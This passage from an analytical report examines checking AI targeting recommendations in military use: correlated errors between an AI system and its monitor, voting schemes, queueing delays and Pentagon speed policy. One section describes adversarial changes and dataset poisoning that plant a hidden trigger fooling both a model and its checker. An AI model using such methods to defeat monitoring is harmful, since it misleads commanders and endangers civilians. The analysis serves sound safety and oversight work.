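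The monitor does not check whether the object is a launcher. If the detector mislabels a farm truck inside the permitted area, and the truck's speed is plausible for a launcher, the output passes. But engineers can read and test every rule. The monitor also uses no training data, so it has none in common with the system it watches, although the people who wrote its rules may share an assumption with that system's designers.

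This makes a monitor's performance easier to demonstrate than the AI's. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that the record does not support broad claims about how agentic systems will behave in military command. They think testing can still support narrower claims once the methods mature, such as the claim that a system stays within constraints that software enforces while it runs. The National Academies propose testing the monitor as well. In this machine counterpart of a reliance drill, testers would make the AI fail through a simulated attack, then see whether the monitor detects it.

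A person or model can still make mistakes when translating an intention into rules. In *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions*, Ko and Lin (2026) simulated a factory with four lines that sort surgical instruments. A language model turned operators' requests into structured instructions, and fixed checks and a simulation then examined the resulting plans. The system intercepted seven of eight invalid inputs, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to almost 100%. One mistranslated priority rule reached the simulation. A simulation can test whether a plan works, but a workable plan may not be the one the operator asked for. In targeting, a commander's restriction could be mistranslated in the same way, and a monitor that worked correctly would then enforce the wrong restriction.

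### How many errors a check removes

Let p be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, and q the share of errors that the check misses. If the check errs independently of the first system, a wrong output gets through only when both fail, so the share of outputs that are wrong and still pass is

p × q.

Now let b be the share of the first system's errors that are common-cause. The check misses all of these. It misses the share q of the rest, which make up 1 − b of the errors. The share that remains is

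p[b + (1 − b)q].

If 1,000 outputs each recommend a strike, with p = 10% and q = 20%, then 100 are wrong and 900 are correct. With no common-cause errors, 20 wrong outputs remain after the check. If half the errors are common-cause, the check misses all 50 of those and 10 of the other 50, so 60 remain. If the check also mistakenly stops 5% of correct outputs, a much lower rate than in the earlier example of 1,000 objects, it stops 45 of them.

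| Common-cause share of errors (b) | Wrong outputs stopped | Wrong outputs remaining | Correct outputs stopped | Wrong share of outputs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 60 | 40 | 45 | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 60 | 45 | 6.6% |
| 0.75 | 20 | 80 | 45 | 8.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 45 | 10.5% |

When b is 0.5, the check stops more correct outputs than wrong ones. When b is 1, it stops only correct outputs, so wrong outputs rise from 10% to 10.5% of those that pass.

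The formula also shows where to direct effort. If b = 0.5, improving the second model until it caught every error that is not common-cause would reduce the remaining errors from 60 to 50. Lowering the common-cause share to 0.25, with the second model unchanged, would reduce them to 40. When shared errors are frequent, using different data therefore removes more errors than using a better model that reads the same data.

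Developers can easily overlook the problem in testing. If they measure the check on errors picked at random, they will find a miss rate of 20% and expect 20 wrong outputs to remain. In this example, however, the check misses 60% of the first system's own errors. To find that figure, they have to run both systems on the same labelled cases and count how many of the first system's errors the second misses.

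In practice, errors do not divide neatly into shared and unshared ones, because some objects are slightly harder than others for every model. The value of b will also change with the weather, the region and the enemy. A value measured on a test range in clear conditions may be much too low for a smoky city.

### When machines disagree, and two-out-of-three voting

When two systems disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Some civilian systems respond by switching to a safe state. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, describes a Swedish railway control system that runs two separate programs and turns signals red if their results differ. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If they differed by more than a set threshold, the system disconnected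 after a short delay, and the crew could fly on and land using backup procedures.

For a planned strike, holding fire is a safe state of this kind. Missile defence has no equivalent, since holding fire may let the missile hit. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), a Naval Postgraduate School report on aids for air defence, warns that an AI system may choose the wrong action when another AI system disagrees with it, and that the threat then reaches friendly targets.

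A third system can break the tie. Under two-out-of-three voting, the force acts on whatever label at least two systems give. If each is wrong with probability p and their errors are independent, exactly two are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p), and all three with probability p³. The probability that the majority is wrong is therefore

3p² − 2p³.

At p = 10% this comes to 2.8%, or 28 wrong results in 1,000 instead of the 100 a single system would give. The formula depends heavily on independence, because squaring p is valid only if an error by one system makes an error by another no more or less likely. Suppose half of each system's errors come from cases that mislead all three. Those cases alone make the vote wrong 50 times in 1,000, and chance errors add about eight more, for a total of about 58, roughly twice what the formula predicts.

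Voting also works only when each system is usually right, and according to the Pentagon's figures, Maven was not usually right in bad weather. If three detectors were each right 30% of the time and voted independently between two labels, the majority would be wrong 78% of the time, compared with 70% for one detector alone.

### Programs written separately that failed together

Doubts about independence are older than language models. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make software reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the versions vote on the output. In an experiment published in 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the method's central assumption, that the versions fail independently, using a simple anti-missile program. The program read simulated radar reflections, determined whether they came from a threat and, if so,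 issued a signal to launch an interceptor.

Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 test cases to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with a reference program's. This took several hundred hours of computer time for each version, or about a second per launch decision on 1984 machines. Modern processors are much faster, so computing is unlikely to be the main delay in a check of this size today. Waiting for another radar sweep or a reply to a query may take longer.

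Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed together. If their failures had been independent, the expected number would have been about 126, based on the test statistic that Knight and Leveson report. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Knight and Leveson's explanation was that some parts of a problem are harder than others and that people make mistakes on the same parts. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles where they should have compared the angles. Comparing cosines works in exact arithmetic but gives wrong answers in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. The first shared faults they examined all involved versions from both universities, so a common teacher does not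 explain them.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of these faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that they could find no evidence in their critics' papers that anyone had tested for independence. They also cited a NASA-led group that had tested 20 programs written by a method close to the one the critics preferred and had reached the same conclusion as they had. A better process may reduce the number of faults, but on this evidence it does not make the remaining ones independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical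 software requires.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment forty years later with AI in place of students. It combined five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting attempts passed the admission test. Across a million cases, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Using different programming languages did little to prevent shared failures, and 81 of the 146 comparable pairs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the programs drew the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

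### How often language models make the same mistake

The same question arises when one language model reviews another's ranking of targets or its draft legal justification. Kim and colleagues measured how often pairs of models pick the same wrong answer, using more than 400 model entries on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random choice.

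These percentages count only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not values of b. A second model lets an error through if it gives the same wrong answer. When there are many possible labels, two wrong models may give different answers, which raises an alarm. When the only labels are "target" and "not a target", two wrong answers are always the same, so this protection disappears.

Buying the system and its check from different companies helps only somewhat. Kim and colleagues found more shared errors between models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture. Yet a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after allowing for company and architecture. If that pattern holds for newer models,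 replacing both the system and its check with more accurate ones will reduce p but increase b.

How much two models' answers differ in meaning is a poor guide to whether the models make the same errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten sets of questions. Their measure of shared failure is zero when two models share no more wrong answers than chance would produce. The score was about 0.14 for both the pairs whose ordinary answers were closest in meaning and those furthest apart. Another measure of difference did predict shared failure. It is based on how well two models' texts compress together, after removing the effect of which characters they use. By this measure, shared failure fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different. A buyer might use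 such a test to choose a checking model, but even the most different pairs failed together more than chance predicts. Tieman and Markou have not tested whether choosing models this way makes a combined system more reliable.

Adding more models does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, so in about nine tenths of the cases where the vote went wrong, at least one model in the minority was right. This suggests that disagreement is more useful as a warning than as a minority vote. A rule that sent every disagreement to a person would have flagged most of the majority's errors. It would also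 have delayed many correct answers, and with 15 models there may be some disagreement on most questions.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, models from three rival companies, on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 1 would mean that their errors always moved together. Earlier research found a correlation of about 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. This is a reason to keep a person among the checks even when a second model is more accurate, provided the person has time to form a separate view.

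All of these measurements concern text, and none comes from a targeting system. The measured values will not apply directly to detectors that find vehicles in images. The causes probably do apply, because image models may also share training data, design and difficult cases. A military that wants a value of b for its own detectors has to measure it.

### Decoys and manipulated inputs

So far the errors have been accidental. An enemy can also look for inputs that both systems will get wrong.

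The simplest case is a decoy. An inflatable rocket launcher is built to look like a real one from above. Two models that see the same photograph will both label it a launcher, and in a sense both are reading the picture correctly. For a good decoy, b is close to 1 however different the models are. The usual result is a wasted weapon, but if the decoy stands in a village, the strike may kill the people who live beside it.

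Manipulated inputs exploit weaknesses in the model more than in human vision. The National Academies describe a well-known demonstration in which small changes to a stop sign made a classifier read it as a speed limit sign. An enemy may be able to prepare such a change on a model it can obtain, without access to the military's own model, because attacks that work on one model often work on others. The same change may therefore also work on the checking model. An attacker can also add altered examples to a public dataset to plant a hidden trigger, such as a painted mark, that later causes a chosen error. If both models were trained on that dataset, the same mark could cause the error in both.

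The National Academies think that attacks needing unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against well-protected military systems, but that camouflage, concealment and deception remain possible even with strong cyber defences. Engineers can train a model on known attacks, but this does not work against new ones and often reduces the model's ordinary performance.

A different sensor helps when it measures a property that the deception does not reproduce. An inflatable launcher has the right outline but no hot engine, and it may reflect radar differently from steel. The enemy can add a heater and metal reflectors, but this makes each decoy more expensive and harder to get right. The sensor helps much less if one model judges its readings and the image together, because an attack may then need to mislead only that model. It does not help at all when the mistake is about who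 is using a building, because a camera and a radar will both show that the building is there.

Second sensors also give the enemy something new to attack. If the weapon stops whenever its sensors disagree, the enemy can cause a false rejection by covering a real launcher so that the heat camera doesn't detect it. Whoever writes the rule for disagreements therefore has to assume that the enemy will learn it.

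### What a correlated check still removes

A correlated check still reduces the number of wrong outputs that pass, as long as b is below 1 and the check catches some of the remaining errors. The experiments that disproved independence also showed this benefit. Knight and Leveson report an average failure rate of 0.0007 for their single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three that vote, a reduction of about 94%. If the errors had been independent, the rate for the groups would have been about 0.0000015. In the NASA programs, voting reduced the rate from 0.006 to 0.0002.

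Ron and colleagues consider their results strong evidence that having AI-written programs vote is useful. Single programs failed an average of 387 times per million cases, and groups of three failed 131 times. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times per million, while the other 47 averaged about 173. Still, no group of three failed more than 419 times per million, so voting protected well against the rare very bad program. It could not remove failures that most of a group's members shared.

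The gain was smaller in a broader test. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Combining five programs increased the share of problems solved without any failure from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent errors would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, that figure fell below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request, which suggests that asking the same model twice in different words is a weak check.

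Whether a gain of this size justifies the check depends on how much harm its false rejections do. In the worked example with b = 0.5, the check stops 40 wrong outputs and 45 correct ones. For planned strikes, the check is probably worthwhile, since staff can review all 85 and restore the correct ones. In missile defence, each of the 45 correct outputs stopped could let a missile through. Running the check in parallel with other steps would save time but would not reduce the number of correct outputs it stops.

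A correlated check can also mislead the people who rely on it. An operator who hears that a second system has confirmed an output will tend to treat this as separate evidence, and automation bias makes the operator less likely to look closer. About one in 44 of the outputs that passed the check would be wrong if it were independent, compared with one in 15 with half the errors in common.

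## What a check costs in time

In missile defence, stopping 45 correct outputs to catch 40 wrong ones may be a poor exchange even before counting the time the check takes. Each check delays the engagement under review. If outputs arrive faster than reviewers can check them, a queue forms, and each output must also wait for the ones ahead of it. During the delay, a real target may drive away or fire first, so the force loses a correct engagement that the check would have approved.

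### The delay to one engagement

A ten-minute check would have taken up less than 1% of the B-2 bombers' flight to Iran in 2025. In the 2003 Baghdad strike, it would have nearly doubled the 12 minutes between receiving the coordinates and bombing the target. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would not have had time for it.

In missile defence, the incoming missile fixes the total time, so any second spent on a check has to come from another step. Jones, Kress and colleagues modelled this at the Naval Postgraduate School in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (2020), dividing the time a threat allows among the steps from finding it to engaging it. A person made the decision in their low-stress scenario, AI assisted in the moderate-stress scenarios, and the system decided by itself in the high-stress one.

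### The queue for 1,000 targets a day

General Kurilla's figure of over a thousand targets every 24 hours is a realistic rate for calculating a queue. Lyngaas reports that, by Kurilla's account, the military's ability to gather and analyse data somewhat limited the pace of operations in Afghanistan, and more data then created a need for more people to review and approve targets. The number of people needed depends on how long each check takes.

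Suppose 1,000 outputs arrive over 24 hours and one person checks each of them.

| Length of check | Person-hours of work | Fewest reviewers on duty at all hours | People, on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 7 | 21 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 42 | 126 |

If each check took 20 seconds, the time that +972's sources gave for Lavender, one reviewer would be busy for less than a quarter of the day. Ten-minute checks would take up about 167 of the 168 hours a day that seven reviewers on duty around the clock provide. That would leave about 80 minutes a day among all seven for meals, hand-overs and any target that needs a phone call.

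Seven reviewers can finish 42 ten-minute checks an hour, while an average of 41.7 targets arrive. With so little slack, a queue builds when targets arrive in bursts. If a new batch of satellite images adds 20 targets at once, the reviewers reduce that backlog by only a third of a target an hour and need 60 hours to clear it. With an eighth reviewer, they can finish 48 checks an hour and clear the same backlog in a little over three hours. Reviewers cannot use quiet spells to get ahead of the next burst, because they cannot check a target before the system flags it.

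Queueing theory gives a formula for this. Take one reviewer, outputs that arrive at random, and checks that vary randomly in length around an average t. If the reviewer is busy for a share u of the time, the average wait before a check begins is

t × u / (1 − u).

The average wait rises steeply as the reviewer's idle share, 1 − u, shrinks, because the formula divides by that share. With ten-minute checks, the average wait is ten minutes if the reviewer is busy half the time, an hour and a half at 90%, and 16.5 hours at 99%.

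Outputs wait less when several reviewers share one queue, because whoever is free takes the next output. The wait still rises sharply as the reviewers approach full use, according to the standard formula for a shared queue, applied to 1,000 targets a day and ten-minute checks.

| Reviewers on duty | Share of time busy | Average wait before the check begins |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99% | about 3 hours |
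| 8 | 87% | 6 minutes |
| 9 | 77% | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 69% | 40 seconds |

These are long-run averages. If seven reviewers started with no backlog, a three-hour queue would take weeks to build up, and the average wait on the first day would be well under an hour. Still, an eighth reviewer adds only 14% to the staff and eventually removes nearly all of the waiting. A headquarters that sets its staffing by dividing the work by the hours available will therefore end up with a queue.

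Demand also changes from day to day. Vision of Humanity (2026), a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, reports more than 13,000 targets struck in Iran by 9 April, an average of a little over 300 a day, compared with 1,000 on the opening day. Three reviewers could handle the average with ten-minute checks, but would get through only 432 targets on a day like the first. Commanders know much of an opening day's target list in advance, so reviewers can check those entries before the war starts, but they can't do that for targets that appear during the fighting.

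### A thousand decisions an hour

US Army leaders hope units will make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" on the battlefield in an hour, 24 times Kurilla's rate. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports this goal in its study of how the 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The number includes decisions to dismiss a target, so the goal is not 1,000 strikes an hour.

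According to Probasco, the corps showed that about 20 people using Maven could match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which had drawn on more than 2,000 staff. Because Maven is in operational use, she leaves out the details of how forces apply it, so the comparison covers staffing but not error rates. C4ISRNET reports that passing a target in these exercises now takes under a minute.

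A thousand decisions an hour is one every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people shared them equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision. If each check took ten minutes, at least 167 reviewers would have to be on duty to keep up.

Vision of Humanity suggests that US forces have reached the benchmark of 1,000 decisions an hour, based on a March 2026 statement by Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East. In the statement, quoted in *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), Cooper wrote that AI tools can turn processes that took hours, and sometimes days, into seconds, and that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. He gave no hourly rate, so the statement does not show that anyone makes decisions at that rate in combat.

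### Targets lost while the check runs

How many targets a delay loses depends on how long their engagement windows last. A simple assumption is that a window is equally likely to close in any given second, however long it has already been open. Windows then follow an exponential distribution. If their average length is T, a delay of d loses this share of opportunities:

L = 1 − exp(−d/T).

A 30-second check loses 5% of windows that average ten minutes. A five-second check, the minimum that ARI proposes, loses 39% if the windows average ten seconds. When the delay d is much shorter than the average window T, the loss is close to d/T, so halving the delay roughly halves the loss.

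| Average window | 5-second delay | 30-second delay | 10-minute delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 39% | 95% | nearly all |
| 1 minute | 8% | 39% | nearly all |
| 10 minutes | 0.8% | 5% | 63% |
| 1 hour | 0.1% | 0.8% | 15% |
| 24 hours | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.7% |

The delay d in the formula includes time spent in the queue. A ten-minute check loses 15% of targets when windows average an hour. If each target first waits an hour for a reviewer, the loss rises to 69%, mostly because of understaffing. When the weapon needs time to arrive anyway, d is only the time by which the check postpones the strike.

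The exponential assumption suits a vehicle that may drive off at any moment, but it fits an incoming missile poorly because radar can estimate when the missile will arrive. If a crew has 60 seconds and its other steps take 40, it has time for a 15-second check, but a 25-second check would leave it too late to engage. The 39% figure is therefore an illustration, not a forecast for any real system. A designer who knows the flight time can fit a check into any spare seconds.

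### When a check is worth its delay

A check is worth its delay when it prevents more harm than it causes. Let p again be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, k the share of wrong outputs that the check stops, and f the share of correct outputs that it stops by mistake. A correct engagement goes ahead only if the check passes it and the window is still open, so the share of correct engagements lost is 1 − (1 − f)(1 − L).

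Let H be the harm done by one wrong engagement. Let V be the cost of failing to engage one real target, including the friendly troops or civilians whom that target goes on to kill. The check is worthwhile if

p × k × H > (1 − p) × [1 − (1 − f)(1 − L)] × V.

The left side is the harm from wrong engagements that the check prevents. The right side combines false rejections with targets lost to delay and values both at V, which accounts for the force's own casualties.

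The table below adds delay to the earlier example, in which 100 of 1,000 outputs were wrong and half the errors were common-cause. The last column shows how many times worse a wrong engagement must be than a lost correct one for the check to break even.

| Case | Wrong engagements prevented | Correct engagements lost | Break-even ratio H/V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned strike, no loss from delay | 40 | 45 | 1.1 |
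| 30-second check, windows average 10 minutes | 40 | 87 | 2.2 |
| 5-second check, windows average 10 seconds | 40 | 381 | 9.5 |
| Same delay, but half of all outputs are wrong | 200 | 212 | 1.1 |

For a planned strike, even the ratio of 1.1 is too high, because staff can review the 45 rejected outputs and restore the correct ones. In the third row, the check would rarely be worthwhile, because a missed missile may kill at least as many people as a wrong engagement, which would put the true ratio at around one or lower.

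In the last row, the delay is the same, but the check's benefit comes much closer to outweighing the harm from the delay. Half of all outputs might be wrong if the sky is full of friendly aircraft and the enemy fires few missiles. A rule that switches off a check whenever time is short ignores how often the outputs are wrong. A missile-defence crew needs to know how often its alarms are false before it can judge whether a five-second delay is too long.

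H and V have no common unit, so the ratio is a judgement for commanders and governments. The formula also assumes that a wrong target is still there after the delay. A school will be, but a civilian car may have left, in which case the delay itself has prevented harm. The inequality is also not a legal test. Under Article 57, a commander who could feasibly have made a check cannot excuse skipping it by placing a high value on the target.

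### What the Air Force measured

If software shortens the steps before a check, a force could add the check and still finish sooner than before. The most detailed public figures come from the US Air Force, which ran three experiments in Las Vegas in 2025 under the name DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each, software teams spent about two weeks building planning tools alongside military air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons in combat. The Air Force then compared people using the tools with people working without them, or compared people's work with the tools' own output.

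| Experiment | Task | People | Software | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | Decide which actions are possible and permitted against an object | Baseline without tools | Decision time seven times shorter with tools | Machine errors "on par" with human ones |
| DASH 2, July | Match weapons to an identified target | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | "On par" with people; one tool 70% valid |
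| DASH 3, September | Build a plan with several steps | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | People 48% valid; best tool 97% |

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that in DASH 1, battle managers first worked through a combat scenario without help and then faced similar scenarios with the new tools. With the tools, teams produced three times as many valid solutions. Because everyone used the tools second, some of the improvement may have come from practice.

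Accounts of DASH 2 disagree about the software's accuracy. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), puts it on par with human performance. But Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, told reporters that the machines' plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he described the errors as subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Both statements could be true if the human plans were also poor, and the 48% result in DASH 3 suggests they may have been.

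The speed figures for DASH 2 also differ. Breaking Defense divided the number of plans by the time taken and got a figure of about 400 times faster. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, said recommendations came 16 times faster, according to *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026). His figure may include the time people spent using the tools, which the eight-second figure excludes.

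*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports the most striking comparison, from DASH 3, and Ohlund's remark that his team saw no hallucinations (confident but false outputs). The 97% figure is for the best of several tools, while the 48% figure is for human performance in general, so the comparison favours the machines. Ohlund gave further caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the people unfamiliar problems under stress, including some about ships and electronic warfare, with about 20 pages to read beforehand. The best tool's maker had reformatted all the data in advance. Generating these plans is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out, and none of the industry tools was ready for operational use.

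Even with these caveats, the software saves enough time to allow for a check. If it cuts a 19-minute task to one minute, a force can add a ten-minute check and still finish eight minutes earlier. It is less certain that the force has enough people to do the checking. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Spending 20 seconds on each of 6,000 solutions would take 33 person-hours, and if 70% were valid, 1,800 would be wrong. A person who reads only the few top-ranked solutions avoids most of this work but relies on the software's ranking.

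The published error rates measure whether a recommendation or plan was sound. DASH 2 began with an already identified target. A plan can be tactically valid even if its target is actually a school, so these results do not show how quickly or accurately people using AI would catch a misidentified target. The Air Force has since reported faster decisions in a follow-on experiment (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*).

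### The case for speed

Armed forces wanted faster targeting long before they had AI tools. According to Vision of Humanity, in 2000 General John Jumper, then head of the US Air Combat Command, wanted to cut the time for destroying newly found targets to "single-digit minutes". Speed matters because a launcher that gets away may fire again. By the loss formula, if launchers stay in place for an average of ten minutes, a process that takes an hour reaches fewer than 1% of them in time, while one that takes five minutes reaches 61%.

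Speed also matters because armies compete with each other. Colonel John Boyd of the US Air Force described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, in which the side that finishes sooner has the advantage because its opponent is reacting to a situation that has already changed. This view is common outside the United States too. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) collects official statements on the subject, including Japan's goal of using AI to accelerate decisions by 2027 and an Australian paper's warning that adversaries who adopt AI are likely to have a "dramatically reduced decision-making cycle".

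Supporters of speed also deny that slow methods are safe. Probasco describes the firing process without Maven as manual and prone to error at many points, from collecting the data to matching the munition. Supporters therefore argue that automation can remove mistakes and save time, and that some of the saved time can go to human judgement.

The Pentagon made speed official policy in the AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026. The memorandum describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). Emil Michael made the same point in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, saying that "speed defines victory in the AI era". In the memorandum's most quoted sentence, Hegseth asks the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".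 He does not define alignment, which usually means that an AI system does what its makers and users intend.

In context, the sentence is mainly about how quickly the department adopts AI. In the same part of the memorandum, Hegseth orders officials to measure how fast they deploy systems, and in the next he asks for the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He did not tell anyone to strike before checking a target, and he set no time limit for approving one.

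The strategy could still affect checks. It requires "operational cycle-time metrics" for seven priority projects, including the Agent Network, whose planned uses extend to carrying out strikes. A second check lengthens cycle time, so adding one will make a project look worse by that measure. The memorandum also calls for measures of usage and mission impact, but does not name a rate of wrong outputs. It lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the board could in principle waive its reviews, although the memorandum does not mention the directive.

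### Replies to the case for speed

The main reply is that arguments from missile defence do not apply to planned strikes. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, accepts that machines may have to act faster than people against missiles and drone swarms, and that some safeguards must then be relaxed. But he argues that bypassing human judgement in planned strikes is far more dangerous than delay, because those strikes carry the greatest risks of escalation and illegality.

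The calculations above support him on planned strikes. With a window of a day, a ten-minute check loses under 1% of targets, so almost all of the burden is staffing. Eight reviewers on duty around the clock would keep the average wait to six minutes, which requires 24 people on three shifts. The 18th Airborne Corps reported matching a cell of more than 2,000 people with about 20, so adding 24 reviewers would still leave a far smaller cell. The reviewers would need the right training and access to the sources, and Talbert acknowledges that separating the person who finds a target from the person who approves it can strain manpower and add delay. Small units may not have enough people to do this.

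Another reply is that wrong engagements reduce military advantage as well as killing civilians. A strike on the wrong object uses up a weapon and leaves the real target free to act. In the Tornado case, the coalition also lost a jet and its crew. Talbert cites open-source accounts of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert, in which decoys drew strikes away from real equipment and one side lost about half its forces. He cautions that the details are limited, and an exercise designed to test deception may exaggerate its effect. The reasoning is still sound. These losses belong in H, so even a commander who cared only about winning would accept some delay to avoid them.

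Talbert also worries that organisations easily favour speed when "every metric rewards momentum and none rewards deliberation". The January strategy gives that concern some basis, since it counts cycle time but not errors. Reporting both would let commanders see whether a faster process also made more mistakes.

Neither side's argument settles whether to run a second check on moving and newly found targets, where windows last for minutes. In the example with ten-minute windows, a 30-second check prevents 40 wrong engagements but loses 87 correct ones. A commander who thinks killing the wrong people is at least three times as bad as letting a launcher escape should run the check. If the launcher is about to fire on a crowded base, the same commander might reasonably skip the check.

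## Checking without holding up every engagement

The 30-second check in that example loses 87 correct engagements, about 42 because of the wait and the other 45 because the check wrongly rejects them. A force can keep the check and reduce the losses from waiting by checking outputs before the fighting starts, checking only some of them, running the check while the weapon is in flight, or giving reviewers software that speeds up their work.

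### Checking before the fighting starts

Many facts a reviewer needs stay the same for months. Staff can confirm in March that a building is a barracks, so nobody has to spend ten minutes on it during an attack in June. They can also check that the no-strike list includes every clinic in a district, or decide that a weapon may engage vehicles in a certain stretch of desert for two hours. When an AI output appears, software only has to compare it with the approved entry or limit, which takes a fraction of a second. Vehicle protection systems leave no time for anything slower, so the crew has to make sure no friendly soldiers are nearby before switching the system on.

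The U.S. Department of Defense directive relies on limits of time and area. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, points out that the earlier version limited only time. He also notes that the new version uses softer wording for testing and training, which once had to "ensure" that weapons met these requirements and now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do.

A limit does not verify what an object is. If a bus drives into the approved stretch of desert, a weapon that mistakes it for a troop carrier may fire. Limits therefore work best for short periods in places where civilians are very unlikely to go. A limit on target type is weaker than a limit on area because the weapon applies it with the same classifier that may be wrong.

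Lists also go out of date, as apparently happened at Minab. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the sites on a list of 1,000 change use each year. After five years without a review, about 96 entries are wrong. If staff recheck every entry once a year, no more than about 20 are wrong at any time, and only about two are wrong a month after a review. At ten minutes for each entry, a full recheck takes 167 person-hours. That is as much work as the day of 1,000 targets in the queueing example, but no target is waiting for it. The true rate of change probably rises in a war, when families shelter in schools and hospitals move, so a commander needs the date of the last check on each entry as well as its result. US doctrine leaves target vetting optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, so a war could begin with an unvetted list.

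Some relevant facts never reach a list. The research organisation CNA found that in most of the civilian harm incidents it analysed, forces knew too little about the civilians in the area. They failed to notice people near the target, mistook civilians for combatants or did not recognise humanitarian work. A better list could have helped forces identify an aid group's warehouse, but it would not have included a family who happened to be walking past.

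### Checking only some outputs

When staff cannot check every output, they can send the riskiest ones to a reviewer and let the rest proceed. They might judge risk by the system's confidence score, the number of civilians nearby or how hard the action would be to undo.

Suppose an AI system recommends 1,000 strikes, and 100 of the recommendations are wrong. The force sends the 300 with confidence scores below 90% to a reviewer, who spends ten minutes on each and stops 80% of the wrong ones. If the scores are reliable, the errors will be concentrated in this group, with, say, 79 there and 21 among the other 700. The reviewer stops 63 of the 79, which leaves 37 wrong recommendations. Reviewing all 1,000 would leave 20 but take more than three times as long.

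The table compares this rule with three others. It also shows the results if the scores stop being reliable and 75% of the outputs in each group are wrong, but the scores stay the same. The figures for the third rule are calculated on the assumption that 100 of the high-scoring outputs are near civilians.

| Rule | Outputs checked | Reviewer hours | Wrong outputs remaining, reliable scores | Wrong outputs remaining, unreliable scores |
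|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 | 750 |
| Check scores below 90% | 300 | 50 | 37 | 570 |
| Also check every output near civilians | 400 | 67 | 34 | 510 |
| Check everything | 1,000 | 167 | 20 | 150 |

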